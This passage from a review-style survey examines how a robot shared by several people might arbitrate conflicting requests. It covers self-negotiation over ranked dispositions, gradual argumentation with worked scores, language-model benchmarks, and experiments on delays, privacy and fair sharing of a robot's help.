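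The poll concerns a conflict between an expert's advice and a user's wish, but the danger to the patient makes it very different from a dispute over a parcel. Its respondents may also not represent the public. In an office, the employer usually owns or leases the robot, so respect for ownership would support the manager's policy but would not help the robot choose between Maya and Chen.

An experiment on household robots comes closer to a clash between a request and a standing rule. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) gave 162 people online one of six written scenarios, 27 per scenario. In one, a user asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but another household member has told it not to use the counter because of ongoing painting. The robot puts the groceries on the table instead. Participants reported more trust and satisfaction when the robot found an alternative and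 explained itself than when it did neither. However, the robot never broke the earlier rule to satisfy the new request, so the study doesn't show whose wish people thought should take priority. No condition offered an alternative without an explanation, so it's also hard to tell how much each contributed.

No one appears to have published an experiment on whether office workers think a robot should obey a manager over a junior colleague, or an occupant over a guest. The caregivers' answers may not apply to offices, because a nurse manager sets priorities to protect residents' health, while a senior colleague may only want a cup of coffee. A useful test would vary rank and urgency separately, so that the manager sometimes has the less urgent errand. Otherwise, people who favoured the manager might just be assuming that a manager's errands are more urgent.

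## Software that arbitrates between users, tested in simulation

Authority rules don't settle every conflict, for example when two people of equal standing want different things in a shared corridor. The robot then needs *arbitration*, a procedure of its own for choosing between requests when it can't meet them all. Civit and colleagues' 2024 paper on robots as mediators lists nine things a robot could do when two users disagree. The right-hand column applies each one to Chen, who wants his parcel moved at 10:14, and Dara, who wants quiet until 10:30.

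| Option | Chen and Dara |
|---|---|
| Do nothing until the users agree | the robot stands still while they talk |
| Follow one wish at random | toss a coin |
| Follow the expert's wish | no help, as neither is an expert |
| Find an intermediate or alternative option | take the slow detour |
| Weigh the wishes and follow the weightiest | wait, if Dara's quiet matters more |
| Weigh the wishes and alternate in proportion | wait on three mornings out of five |
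| Run an optimisation algorithm | maximise the sum or product of ratings |
| Discuss with one user to refine their wish | ask Chen whether 10:30 would do |
| Discuss with all users to reach agreement | ask both to settle on a time |

If the robot stands still until Chen and Dara agree, it favors Dara, who gets her quiet by not answering. If it talks to everyone, it has to disturb Dara by knocking on her door. Asking only Chen would take little effort and would tell the robot whether a courier is coming.

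Civit and colleagues also distinguish four levels of explanation. The robot can act without giving a reason, give a reason that doesn't mention other people, say that another user wants something different, or explain why that user wants it. At the last level, Chen might learn that Dara is on a confidential call. That could make him more patient, but he arguably has no right to know it.

In an example from Civit and colleagues, a nutritionist has told a home robot that its user should have less sugar, and the user asks for a soda. The robot can offer water and mention the nutritionist's advice. It can also report back that the user took the water but seemed unhappy, so that the nutritionist can consider allowing a few sodas a week. An office robot could likewise report back to a manager who wrote a rule on quiet hours and then forgot about it. The researchers offered these ideas as a starting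 point for research and did not test them.

### Self-negotiation, step by step

Reichert and colleagues wrote a working program that weighs users' wishes against each other. It builds on RobEthiChor, a 2025 system in which two robots, each acting for one user, negotiate over something both need, such as a lift. In the newer method, which the researchers call *self-negotiation*, a single robot represents both users in a negotiation within its own software and decides whose goal to pursue.

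Each user first ranks a list of *dispositions*, which are statements about who should have precedence, from 1 to 5. The paper gives these ranks for the two people in the shopping mall, Alice and Bob:

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| people with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| people in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| people with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
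| people with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

Each user's ranks apply to everybody, so Alice's 5 for health conditions helps Bob if he is ill. The robot also records which conditions are true of each person. Alice has a small child and is in a hurry, and Bob is elderly. The *ethical impact* of a request is the sum of the ranks for the conditions that apply to the person making it. The robot calculates it separately from Alice's ranks and from Bob's, so the same request can have two different scores.

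The negotiation then runs as follows:

1. The robot makes an offer on behalf of the person who interrupts, consisting of their goal and one of their conditions.
2. Using the ranks of the person it is already serving, it compares that offer with all of that person's own conditions together.
3. If the offer scores strictly higher, the robot accepts it and switches to the newcomer.
4. Otherwise the two sides swap roles, and each side adds one more condition every time its turn comes round.
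5. If one side has no more conditions to add, the negotiation ends without agreement and the robot uses a default rule, such as first come, first served.

In the paper's example, the robot is already guiding Alice when Bob interrupts. By Alice's ranks, Bob's age scores 2 and her two conditions score 4 + 3 = 7, so the robot rejects his offer. On Alice's behalf, it then offers the fact that she has a small child. By Bob's ranks, the child scores 5 and his age scores 4, so the robot accepts this offer and continues guiding Alice.

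The advantage of this result is that the robot never adds Alice's points to Bob's, so a 4 doesn't have to mean the same thing to both of them. Alice goes first because each person's own rankings favor that order. Laws are separate from the procedure, and an emergency can override it at any time.

### When the two sets of ranks disagree

Alice's and Bob's ranks don't always agree. Suppose Alice is in a hurry but has no child with her. By her ranks, urgency beats old age by 3 to 2, but by Bob's, old age beats urgency by 4 to 3. Neither offer succeeds, so the robot stays with Alice under first come, first served, the same result a simple queue would have given.

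People can also be too generous. Suppose Alice has a small child and no urgency, and Bob has a health condition instead of being elderly. Alice ranks his health above her child by 5 to 4, and Bob ranks her child above his health by 5 to 3. Since the robot starts with the newcomer's offer and accepts it, whoever interrupts gets the robot.

The result can also depend on the order in which the robot discloses conditions. Suppose that in this second case Bob interrupts and has crowd anxiety as well as the health condition. If the robot discloses the health condition first, the offer wins 5 to 4. If it discloses the anxiety first, the offer fails 3 to 4 and Alice keeps the robot. The rule sets how many conditions the robot discloses in each round but not which comes first. In the paper's original case the order makes no difference, because Alice already has the robot and would keep it under the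 default rule.

Disclosing one condition at a time makes sense when two robots negotiate and each wants to reveal as little as possible. Here one robot holds both people's data from the start, as Reichert and colleagues acknowledge, and it deletes the loser's data. They prefer gradual disclosure because it makes the reasoning easier to explain. Comparing both people's full lists of conditions at once would remove the effect of disclosure order, but the designer would still have to choose a rule for when both people give way.

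A user usually gains by claiming more conditions, since each one adds at least a point under anyone's ranks. Suppose Bob, who is elderly in the original case, also claims a health condition and crowd anxiety, and the robot discloses those two first. Under Alice's ranks they score 5 + 3 = 8 against her 7, so Bob takes the robot from Alice, whose child needs a bathroom. His only risk is that the robot might disclose a weak claim before a strong one.

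Users can also gain by giving false ranks, mainly when the robot is already serving them. If the robot is serving Bob, and he ranks elderly people 5 and everyone else 1, no newcomer can outscore him unless they are elderly too. Reichert and colleagues assume that users cooperate, except in claiming emergencies, which the robot verifies. They leave strategic users for later work. Unlike a token budget, their method doesn't penalize false claims.

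With three or more people, Reichert and colleagues suggest running several two-person negotiations and combining the results, but they haven't settled how. One difficulty is that the results can form a cycle, like the votes on quiet hours, even if every pair agrees. Suppose three colleagues want the robot, and their ranks order the three claims like this:

| Whose ranks | First | Second | Third |
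|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Chen | Maya | Omar |
| Omar | Maya | Omar | Chen |
| Chen | Omar | Chen | Maya |

Maya and Omar both put Maya ahead of Omar. Omar and Chen both put Omar ahead of Chen. Chen and Maya both put Chen ahead of Maya, so nobody comes first overall.

An office would need its own list of dispositions, such as precedence for people with a visitor waiting. Reichert and colleagues warn that designers may build their own ethical beliefs into the list, and recommend involving ethicists or user groups. The method also leaves out how long an errand takes and how much of it the robot has finished, so the robot could abandon Chen's parcel one minute from the door. Reichert and colleagues are considering a small handicap for newcomers to account for this. Dara would have no part in the negotiation because she has made no request.

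### What ninety correct answers show

Reichert and colleagues tested the program on a simulated robot standing in front of two rooms, one for each user's request. They invented ten users with different conditions and ranks. Either user in each of the 45 possible pairs could interrupt the other, which gave 90 cases. They worked out the expected answer to each case by hand, and the program's answers matched all 90.

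The researchers derived the expected answers from the users' profiles and conditions, so the match shows that the code follows its specification. It doesn't show that the specification is good, or that a real Bob would accept being turned away. The researchers also report that each pair gave the same outcome whichever user interrupted. This doesn't hold for the overly generous pair, so the ten invented users can't have included such a pair.

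The program is fast enough to use in a corridor. In a separate test with up to 100 dispositions per user, it took about 1.0 second for the smallest cases and 1.4 to 1.6 seconds for the largest, apart from a few slower runs. Loading the newcomer's data took about one second of that. No users took part in either test. Reichert and colleagues propose user studies next, partly to find out whether people's stated priorities match how they feel about the robot's decisions.

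### Weighing reasons for and against

Self-negotiation reduces a person's case to a few conditions from a fixed list. In their 2025 paper on conflicting preferences, Civit and colleagues instead have the robot use the reasons people give. Their method is *gradual argumentation*, in which a program links each reason to the claims it supports or attacks and calculates how strong every claim is. Reasons can also come from the robot's own observations, such as a person losing their balance. The possible decisions are claims too, and they all start out equally strong.

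Every claim or reason has a *base score* *τ* between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the program considers anything else. Let *E* be the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers. Its final strength is

*τ* + (1 − *τ*) · *E*²/(1 + *E*²) if *E* is positive, and

*τ* − *τ* · *E*²/(1 + *E*²) if *E* is zero or negative.

With a base score of 0.5, net support of 1 makes the fraction one half and raises the strength to 0.75, while a net attack of 1 lowers it to 0.25. Small imbalances have little effect on strength. For example, net support of 0.1 raises it only to 0.505. But the robot chooses the strongest option, however small its lead.

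In the case study, a robot tests older adults for frailty by checking their balance and walking. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it and the patient may not. In the first example, the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people deserve a second chance. The patient's reason for not repeating is a lack of time. All three reasons have a strength of 0.5 and count directly for one option and against the other, so *E* for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Repeating gets a final strength of 0.6 and not repeating gets 0.4.

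The patient then loses balance, which raises the strength of another argument, that there is a risk of falling, from 0.5 to 0.6. This argument counts against repeating, so *E* drops to −0.1. Repeating now has a strength of 0.495 and not repeating has 0.505, so the robot stops repeating tests.

In a second example the roles are reversed. A busy caregiver doesn't want to repeat tests and gives that reason a base score of 0.9. The patient wants an accurate result and scores that at 0.7. The robot decides against repeating them, by 0.52 to 0.48. When some patients cancel, the caregiver lowers the base score from 0.9 to 0.6, and the robot decides to repeat the tests, by 0.505 to 0.495.

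The method adapts quickly and anyone can check the arithmetic, but a lead of 0.01 is a weak reason to overrule somebody. Civit and colleagues suggest the robot could ask the users for more input when two options tie exactly. It might be sensible to ask whenever the gap is small.

How much a reason counts also depends on how the designer links it. With every reason in play, a reason linked directly to an option, such as "I'm short on time", changes the option's strength by 0.11 to 0.15. A reason that only supports another reason, as "I have another appointment soon" supports "I'm short on time", changes it by about 0.01. If the designer had linked the appointment directly to the option, it would probably count about ten times as much.

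Civit and colleagues also ran every possible combination of reasons, giving each reason a base score of 0.5. When the caregiver wanted to repeat and the patient did not, the robot decided not to repeat in 83% of 262,144 combinations. Much of this caution comes from counting every combination equally. Any one of four observations triggers the argument about falling, so the argument is present in 15 of every 16 combinations, but it would presumably apply less often among real patients. Without the arguments about falling, the robot chose to repeat in 39% of combinations and not to in about 50%, and the rest were ties.

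The published algorithm has a more serious problem when everybody agrees, because it uses the strengths to choose freely among the options only if people's preferences conflict. If the caregiver and the patient both want to repeat a test, the robot repeats it, even if it has just detected a risk of falling. Likewise, if Chen and Omar agreed in an office, the robot would do what they wanted regardless of anything it had noticed about people nearby who hadn't stated a wish.

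If Dara did state a reason, the method could at least take it into account. Suppose Chen's reason is the courier and Dara's is a telephone call, both with a strength of 0.5, so that going now ties with waiting. The robot then sees that Dara's door is shut and treats this as a reason, also with a strength of 0.5, to think noise won't disturb her. That lowers the strength of her reason to 0.4, and going now wins by 0.505 to 0.495. The shut door breaks the tie in favor of going now, although Dara may have shut it because of the noise.

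Civit and colleagues prove that, except in some extreme cases, a new reason in favour of an option improves its position relative to the others. This lets the robot respond to new information, but it also gives an advantage to anyone who can think of one more reason, just as self-negotiation gives an advantage to users who add conditions. The researchers suggest that a future version could look for users who manipulate it.

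Somebody also has to set the base scores. Giving a caregiver's medical reasons more weight might improve decisions, but Civit and colleagues warn that it could favour caregivers at the expense of patients' autonomy. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) describes a way to derive the scores from each user's own ranking of the reasons. That would show which of Dara's reasons matters most to her, but not whether it matters more than Chen's top reason, so it would still be difficult to compare ratings between people.

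The reasons in the case study came from design sessions with health professionals and patients, and from watching robot sessions in a care facility. The only evidence for the decisions is worked examples and calculations. As of May 2026, Civit was still planning the user studies.

### Language models as arbiters

A large language model can work from an ordinary-language description of a conflict, so nobody has to list conditions or link reasons in advance. Civit and colleagues are wary of letting one decide alone, because it may invent facts or repeat biases from its training data, and its decisions are hard to trace. Researchers have tested such models mostly on household scenes, and only some of the tests involve two people who want different things.

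*COMMET* uses language models both to detect a conflict and to choose a response. To notice a second person who wants the robot, it compares the speech it overhears with stored examples. If the closest match scores above 0.88 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the system assumes the person is addressing the robot. It then sends the scene to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which predicts the first user's preferred response from that user's answers to five sample conflicts of the same kind. Each answer includes one of three levels of urgency. The published accuracy figures measure how well the system detects conflicts, not its predictions of users' preferences, and they combine interruptions by people with missing objects and closed doors.

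*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests whether models follow an instruction about which value to put first. Its benchmark, RobotValues, has 8,707 computer-generated household images, each with a description of the situation and about seven possible actions. In one scene, the robot has orders to clear a storage area while a woman sits absorbed in mementos from an open box. The researchers labeled each action with the value it serves, using reactions that language models wrote for the people affected.

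Han and colleagues tested ten models that can interpret images, most of them small enough to run on a robot. Without instructions about which value to put first, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the instructions named a value that differed from a model's default choice, the models picked a suitable action only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time, compared with about 20% for choosing at random. Writing "put privacy first" in the settings of an office robot that ran one of these models might therefore make little difference. But training on the benchmark raised one model's score on such cases from 18% to 78%.

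These figures concern conflicts between values, which aren't necessarily conflicts between people. About 61% of the images show only one person, and in their main results Han and colleagues give no separate score for scenes where two people want different things.

Kim and colleagues come closer with LUDIUS, the benchmark of simulated households. One of its 15 skills, negotiation and persuasion, covers conflicts of interest. In one example, a resident with a cold is in the living room and has asked for no air conditioning. Another resident feels hot and asks the robot to turn it on there. A good response is to mention the cold and offer to cool the second resident's own room instead.

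Six leading models, each the best from its developer, averaged between 63% and 68% on negotiation in the three general household sets, making it one of their three weakest skills. They averaged about 88% on changing course after a correction. The negotiation score covers requests that break safety rules and residents who stand in a doorway, as well as conflicts between two people's wishes.

The pass rate depended heavily on the model. On the separate set of episodes involving several people at once, GPT-6 Astra passed 77% and GPT-4o, the model used in COMMET, passed 13%. A second model rated Astra's intended response as appropriate in 90% of these episodes, so in many of its failures Astra chose a sound response but carried it out badly.

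Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome and acknowledge that this simplifies situations where several responses would be acceptable. In the air-conditioning example and the earlier one about Margaret's notebook, the first person's wish stands and the second person gets an alternative. A household that gave priority to the latest request would consider some of the "correct" answers mistakes. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with its designers about who should give way. Language models simulate the residents who react to the robot.

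Civit plans to divide the work between the two approaches. A language model would draw out people's reasons in conversation and interpret their complaints, and the argumentation program would make the decision. Because the program runs quickly, the robot could work out how a change would affect later decisions, warn the user and wait for confirmation. Chen might then learn, before marking every parcel as vital, that doing so would send the robot along the noisy route past Dara's door every morning.

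## Experiments on delaying one person's errand for another

The residents in Kim and colleagues' benchmark were programs, so it could not show how people react to being kept waiting. Carter, Hiatt and Rosenthal (2022), in *You're delaying my task?!*, asked people what they thought of a robot that keeps somebody waiting. In their online study, a robot had a delivery to make and an inspection to carry out. In some versions it finished one job before starting the other, and in others it interleaved them. The inspection was explained as another person's request, explained as the robot's curiosity, or left unexplained.

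People rated the robot as more competent when it finished one task before starting another. When it switched between tasks, they responded best if it was doing the inspection for another person.

The first result is awkward for scheduler designers because interleaving errands often saves time overall. Suppose the robot has just set off on Chen's 20-minute parcel run when Maya asks for a printout. If it finishes the parcel run first, Chen's errand is done at minute 20 and Maya's at minute 24. If it makes a two-minute stop for the printout on the way, Maya might have her pages at minute 8 and Chen his parcel at minute 22. Their combined wait is 14 minutes shorter. But Chen notices only that his parcel is late, and if he judges the robot by his errand alone, he has some reason to rate it lower. A competence rating of this kind may measure how well the robot sticks to one job rather than how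 useful it is to everyone on the floor.

A robot can sometimes interleave requests without delaying anyone. Hiatt (2021), in *Final Report*, describes a security robot on patrol whose director walks up and asks how its day is going. The robot can answer while it continues down the hallway. An errand that requires a second stop can rarely be interleaved without a delay.

The curiosity condition follows earlier work. *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot* used three online video surveys, with 264 participants in total, to test reactions to a robot that leaves its task to look at something else. People saw this behavior as curiosity, but they also thought the robot was less competent. Their opinion of it fell less if it acknowledged or explained what it was doing. An office robot has little reason to explore during a delivery, but if it stops for Maya's printout without saying so, Chen can't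 tell the stop from idle wandering or a fault.

### Requesters and observers

In 2024, Carter and colleagues published two further studies in which people met the robot in person. One compared requesters, whose errand the robot was doing, with observers, who only watched. In the other, the robot took a detour while walking participants to an office. People accepted small delays when the robot justified them, and observers often judged the robot more harshly than requesters did.

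The walk to the office is the closest of the delay experiments to the case of Omar's visitor. It also tests a more demanding delay than a late parcel, because a visitor has to follow the robot to the printer and stand beside it, while Chen can keep working when the robot stops there.

Several things could explain why requesters and observers gave different ratings. A requester gets what they asked for, while an observer gets nothing from the errand and may notice mainly the inefficiency. The requester also knows whether they are in a hurry, which an observer has to guess. Or requesters may be polite about a robot that has just done something for them. If observers overestimate the harm, a designer should rely on the requesters' ratings, but the observers' ratings may be more accurate if requesters are being polite.

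Participants in online studies are always closer to observers than to people waiting for a delivery. Researchers can ask them to imagine that the delivery is theirs, but nothing they need is late. The drop in perceived competence that Carter and colleagues measured online in 2022 may therefore be larger than it would be among people who had actually sent for the robot. The study's comparison between explanations is probably more reliable, since people in every condition judged the robot from the same position. The same caution applies to Lee, Praveena and Mutlu's online scenarios about household robots.

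Onlookers' opinions still matter in an office, though. A robot that runs 20 errands a day and passes five people on each will have 100 encounters with onlookers and 20 with requesters. Colleagues who have never used the robot will judge it by what they see in the corridor, and they may include the manager who decides whether to renew its lease.

A small delay is harder to define. Two minutes is a tenth of Chen's parcel run but a fifth of the time it takes to guide Omar's visitor, and people may judge the delay by either the minutes or the proportion. The deadline matters too. If the parcel leaves at 10:14, it arrives at 10:34, so a two-minute detour makes no difference if the courier collects at 10:40. Chen might accept each such detour separately, but four would delay the parcel until 10:42, after the courier has gone. Haigh anticipated this problem, which her fixed limit on the length of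 a detour in the ROGUE planner wouldn't prevent unless it also covered the total.

### Noticing that two people disagree

In the studies of delay, the robot already knows about both jobs. When people are in the same room, it may first have to recognise that their wishes conflict. In *Service robots in a multi-party setting*, Söderlund and Natorina (2024) tested whether people value this ability, using a kitchen robot whose users made conflicting demands. People found the robot more useful and gave it a better overall evaluation when it was good at detecting the conflict than when it was poor at it.

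But a robot that detects a conflict still has to decide what to do about it. It might tell Chen that Dara has asked for quiet and then drive past Dara's door anyway, and Dara would have little reason to value that it noticed. A useful experiment would have the robot notice the conflict every time but vary whose wish it follows, to show whether people still like an attentive robot when it decides against them.

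An experiment that compares only a high and a low level of ability also can't show how much detection is enough. A robot that looks for conflicts will sometimes find one where none exists. If it stops Chen every morning to ask whether Dara might mind, he may prefer a robot that detects fewer conflicts. Detection is also easier in the kitchen than it would be in an office, because people in the kitchen can hear one another's requests. In an office, Chen and Dara may be in different rooms, and Dara may have said nothing to anyone.

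### Letting people know that they are next

A person who has to wait may also wonder whether the robot has registered the request. *A considerate care robot able to serve in multi-party settings* (Kobayashi, Gyoda and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot designed to serve tea to older people in care facilities. The researchers thought that much of the frustration of waiting came from robots not reacting to a second request while dealing with the first. Their robot recognises a raised hand as a request. If it is busy with someone else, it gestures "please wait" and continues serving that person.

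The group also developed a version that shows the order of service. While serving one person, the robot turns its face to the next, so that this person and others nearby can tell who will be served next. The researchers based this behaviour on scenes from a day-care facility. They built a prototype, asked users for their impressions, and reported that the behaviour was effective.

If the robot says "please wait" to Maya and Omar, both know it has noticed them, but neither knows who will go first. If it turns to Omar, both know he is next, but the order becomes harder to change. CoBot's scheduler recalculates the whole timetable whenever a new booking arrives, so a robot that used it could promise Omar the next turn and have to retract that a minute later. An office that announces positions in the queue would do well to fix the next errand once the robot has announced it, and let the scheduler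 rearrange only the rest.

How a robot behaves can also affect who asks it for help. Yamazaki, Kawashima and colleagues studied how visitors to Japanese day-care centres got help from human staff (*Prior-to-request and request behaviors within elderly day care*). Visitors watched the caregivers first, and whether they then asked depended on whether a caregiver seemed available. If people treat robots similarly, a robot that always looks busy may discourage hesitant people and mostly serve those who don't mind interrupting, so its queue would understate the real demand.

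*How Can Robot's Gaze Ratio and Body Direction Show an Awareness* examines how a robot can use its gaze and body direction to show which of several people has priority. A robot that glances at one person to reassure them could therefore lead another to think they matter less.

When the robot arrives, it has to make clear whose errand it was doing. *One Soy Latte for Daniel* (2024) tested this with a robot waiter and groups of customers. The robot did best when it adapted its path and stopping place to the customer and displayed the order. Customers then understood its intention more accurately, more orders reached the right person, and people thought better of the robot and its service. But individuals in the same group had different experiences, so someone can feel overlooked even when the average result is good.

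Most of these signals work only when everyone is in the same room. Omar can't see the robot turn its face to him if he is at his desk and it is in another corridor. He needs a message on his phone, and the message has to be true. "Your printout is on its way" would be false while the robot was still unloading Chen's parcel. Kim and colleagues' benchmark includes residents who ask about a job's progress. The robot must distinguish completed steps from the current one and those still to come, and it fails if it claims that unfinished work is done.

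### Personal matters in front of other people

"Somebody else needs me" was the best-received reason for interleaving, but it also reveals something about the other person. Maya might well mind if the robot told Chen that it was taking her to see the company nurse, though few people would mind if it told him that it had stopped for their printout.

Reig, Luria and colleagues (2020), in *Not Some Random Agent*, studied what people think when one robot deals with two people's affairs in front of both. They recruited 24 pairs of people who already knew each other and asked them to imagine that they were friends from work. The robot had a cardboard body about five feet tall, a tablet computer for a head and a small wheeled base. A researcher controlled it and played its lines, mostly from a script.

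Each pair tried three designs, which differed in the *agents*, or software characters, that spoke through the robot. The table shows how many participants found each design the most comfortable.

| Design | Who speaks through the robot | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Singular agent | one character that serves everybody | 13 |
| Personal service agents | a separate character for each customer, managed by the business | 5 |
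| Life agents | each person's own assistant, which also follows them to other devices | 22 |

Three more people found the singular agent and the life agents equally comfortable, and five had no preference or didn't answer. But participants rated the life agents less trustworthy than the singular agent, partly because they doubted that one assistant could be an expert in everything.

Each pair tried the three designs in different settings, one in a clinic, one in a department store and one in a hotel. The researchers varied the combinations so that eight pairs experienced each one. This balances the settings across the group, but a person who preferred the life agent may have been comparing it in a hotel with another design in a clinic.

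The most direct test of personal information was in the clinic. The robot welcomed both people by name and guided each of them through checking in, waiting and getting a flu shot. If they had life agents, one person's assistant announced that a package had arrived at home, and the other's announced that a flight was late. Some participants found the announcements useful, but others found them strange or awkward. Reig and colleagues suggest that news of a flight may be appropriate even in a clinic, because it can change someone's plans for the day. Participants were more worried about what an assistant might mention next, and in front of whom. Many wanted to be able to turn such announcements off, temporarily or permanently.

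Nobody objected to the robot recognising them as they walked into the clinic, but one participant asked how it knew that the two of them were happy to be recognised in front of each other. Another thought that coworkers comfortable enough to visit a clinic together could share a robot there. It is unclear from these comments what should happen in an office, where people don't choose who else is in the corridor.

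People also wanted to know whom the robot was serving, and asked for a "clear indication" of when it had finished with one person and begun with the other. One participant complained that after going over to help their companion, the robot turned and more or less shouted across the room instead of coming back. Participants also wanted the robot to show how busy it was, how much it could handle at once and whether it had heard them correctly. They cared about this kind of information more than about efficiency or humanlike manners. This supports the tea-serving robot's approach and suggests that office workers might accept a slightly slower robot if it tells them what it is doing.

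The hotel scene came closest to a conflict between requests. Each person had a list of requirements for dinner, covering diet, location and budget, and the pair had to find a restaurant that satisfied both lists. In two of the designs, each person had an agent that searched on their behalf. Participants disliked the idea of agents chatting to each other or "talking behind their back", but they accepted conversations that helped balance the users' needs. One participant, who discovered that a companion was vegetarian, welcomed the chance to learn about him quickly. The task was easier than Chen and Dara's problem because the agents were looking for a restaurant that suited both people and didn't have to decide which person should lose out.

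Participants were more afraid that a robot serving several people would get their information "mixed up" with somebody else's than that it would pass on secrets deliberately, which they rarely suspected of the agents. In an office, such a robot might read Maya's reminder aloud at Chen's desk, so an ordinary delivery error would become a breach of privacy.

Reig and colleagues recommend that a public robot should not host two people's agents at once unless they have opted in. They also recommend that it say whether a third party can access a conversation's data, and that it show repeatedly which user it is helping. In an office, that last recommendation conflicts with privacy. A screen reading "on an errand for Maya" helps Chen understand the delay, but it also shows everyone along the route whom the robot is helping.

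It would help to send Chen a private message saying, "I have another errand on the way and will be two minutes late." This gives the reason people received best without naming Maya or saying what her errand is for. On a small floor, Chen may see the robot outside Maya's door anyway. Leaving out her name would then protect her privacy very little, though the purpose of her errand would still be private.

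### The twentieth delay

Reig and colleagues' sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and each participant received $35. The experiments on delay were also short. They mostly involved strangers who had little to lose if a delivery came late, and no participant had to share the robot with the same people the next day.

Suppose Chen sends a parcel on each of 20 working days and the robot stops for Maya's printout every time. He loses 40 minutes over the month, and she saves 320. If the robot also stops for his errands during hers, both may save time overall, and he has a good reason to accept the detours. If her desk is on his route but his is never on hers, only he is delayed. He might rate the first delay as acceptable and the twentieth as an imposition, even if each lasts two minutes and comes with the same polite message. Or he might stop noticing the delays. Some of Reig and colleagues' participants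 were surprised by an announcement at first but imagined getting used to such announcements.

Ratings also don't measure what people would do. Chen might think the robot less competent but keep booking it because it still saves him a walk, or he might give it a kind rating and start carrying his own parcels. An office with a booking system could find out by choosing at random which errands get a short detour, giving a reason for half of the delays, and recording who books the robot again over the following weeks. It should also count requests from the people who benefit, since a detour that loses one regular user may bring in another.

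## Experiments on unequal shares of a robot's help

If the robot stops for Maya on each of Chen's runs, Chen gets less help than she does, even if the robot sends a polite message about each delay. Researchers have studied unequal help mostly with games, where they can count exactly how much help each player receives.

In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2020), Claure, Chen and colleagues had pairs of people play an online version of Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks into rows. Only one player could steer the blocks at a time, and a program that the players knew as a robot decided whose turn it was. Because the pair shared one score, giving the better player more turns could raise it, but the program first had to determine which player was better.

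### How a guaranteed minimum works

A *multi-armed bandit* problem involves choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the Tetris game, the options are the players. If the program always chose whoever had scored better so far, one unlucky turn at the start could shut out the better player. The *upper confidence bound* rule avoids this by giving each player *i* the index

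average score so far + 2√(ln *T* / *nᵢ*),

where *T* is the number of turns in the game and *nᵢ* is the number player *i* has had. The player with the higher index gets the next turn. The second term is large for somebody who has had few turns, so the program keeps testing a player until the evidence against them is strong.

Suppose one player scores 0.6 per turn on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other scores 0.3. In a game of 30 turns, the rule gives the stronger player about 19 turns and the weaker player about 11. This player does fairly well because the program's estimates of the players' scores are still uncertain, but in a very long game the weaker player's share would shrink towards zero.

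Claure and colleagues prevent this by reserving turns. With a 25% minimum, the game runs in cycles of four turns. One player gets the first, the other gets the third, and the rule assigns the second and fourth. With a 33% minimum, the cycle has three turns. Each player gets one, and the rule assigns the other. With a 50% minimum, the players alternate. The minimum can't exceed an equal share, so four colleagues sharing an office robot would take turns if each had a 25% minimum.

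The researchers prove that in a long game the program performs almost as well as it would by giving every unreserved turn to the better player. Their comparison excludes the reserved turns, so the proof doesn't show how much the minimum lowers the team's performance.

### Weaker players and trust

The researchers recruited 290 people through Amazon's online marketplace and analysed data from 282 of them. Of these, 90 played with the 25% minimum, 98 with 33% and 94 with 50%. Each game had 30 turns of seven blocks. Afterwards, players rated how fair their own share and their partner's share had been, and how far they trusted the system to distribute the blocks well. The researchers classed the better performer in each pair as strong and the other as weak.

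Weak players trusted the system significantly less with a 25% minimum than with 33%. Trust was also lower at 25% than at 50%, but that difference was not significant. The evidence is weak because, although the paper reports a *p* value of 0.025 for the overall comparison of the three groups, its test statistic corresponds to about 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three minimums. Within the 25% group, weak players rated their own share at 3.97 out of 7 and strong players rated theirs at 4.82. This difference was significant, but the researchers tested for it only after noticing it in the data. Some players disliked an unequal share even though they accepted the reason for it. One thought that giving the more competent player more turns "makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

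Team scores did not differ significantly either, and the median was higher when the shares were more equal. Weak players seemed to score less per turn when they had fewer turns, perhaps because they made less effort. But the two minimums were fairly close. A weak player who received only the reserved turns would have had 8 of the 30 turns with a 25% minimum and about 10 with a 33% minimum. The result therefore can't show that equal sharing doesn't lower the team's score when one person is much better than the other.

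A smaller share also meant a longer wait. If the strong player got every unreserved turn, the weak player waited one turn between their own with the 50% minimum, two with 33% and three with 25%. Claure and colleagues suggest that both the longer wait and having fewer turns lowered trust, but their design can't separate the two effects. The distinction matters in an office because a scheduler can often space Chen's errands more evenly without giving him more of them.

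### When a robot favours one player

*Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2018) used a physical robot arm, which the Tetris players never saw, to hand wooden blocks to people building a tower together. In this laboratory study with 124 participants, the arm's division of the blocks affected how people saw the team's performance and how teammates related to each other. The arm had no face or voice and only picked blocks up and put them down, so an office robot that silently delivers parcels could plausibly have similar effects.

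Unequal help from a robot may also affect colleagues' opinions of each other. Claure (2024), in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions*, reports that people who received more from a machine had "feelings of empowerment over their teammates". If the robot favours Maya, Chen may therefore resent her as well as the robot.

In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024), 40 people each played Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter. A second robot, Nao, could help either side. Participants earned a dollar for each two-minute round they won. In the first round, Nao changed sides after every ten alien spaceships it shot. In each of the other two rounds, it spent one minute helping only one player and the other minute helping both equally. It favoured the participant in half the sessions and Shutter in the rest.

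On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the fairness of Nao's support at 3.48 in the equal round and about 1.6 in the unequal ones. Even participants whom Nao favoured didn't see the extra help as fair. Their ratings averaged 2.45 over the three rounds, compared with 1.96 for the others, a difference that was not quite significant. They did cite bias less often, in 11% of their explanations for Nao's behaviour, compared with 23% among participants who saw Nao favour Shutter.

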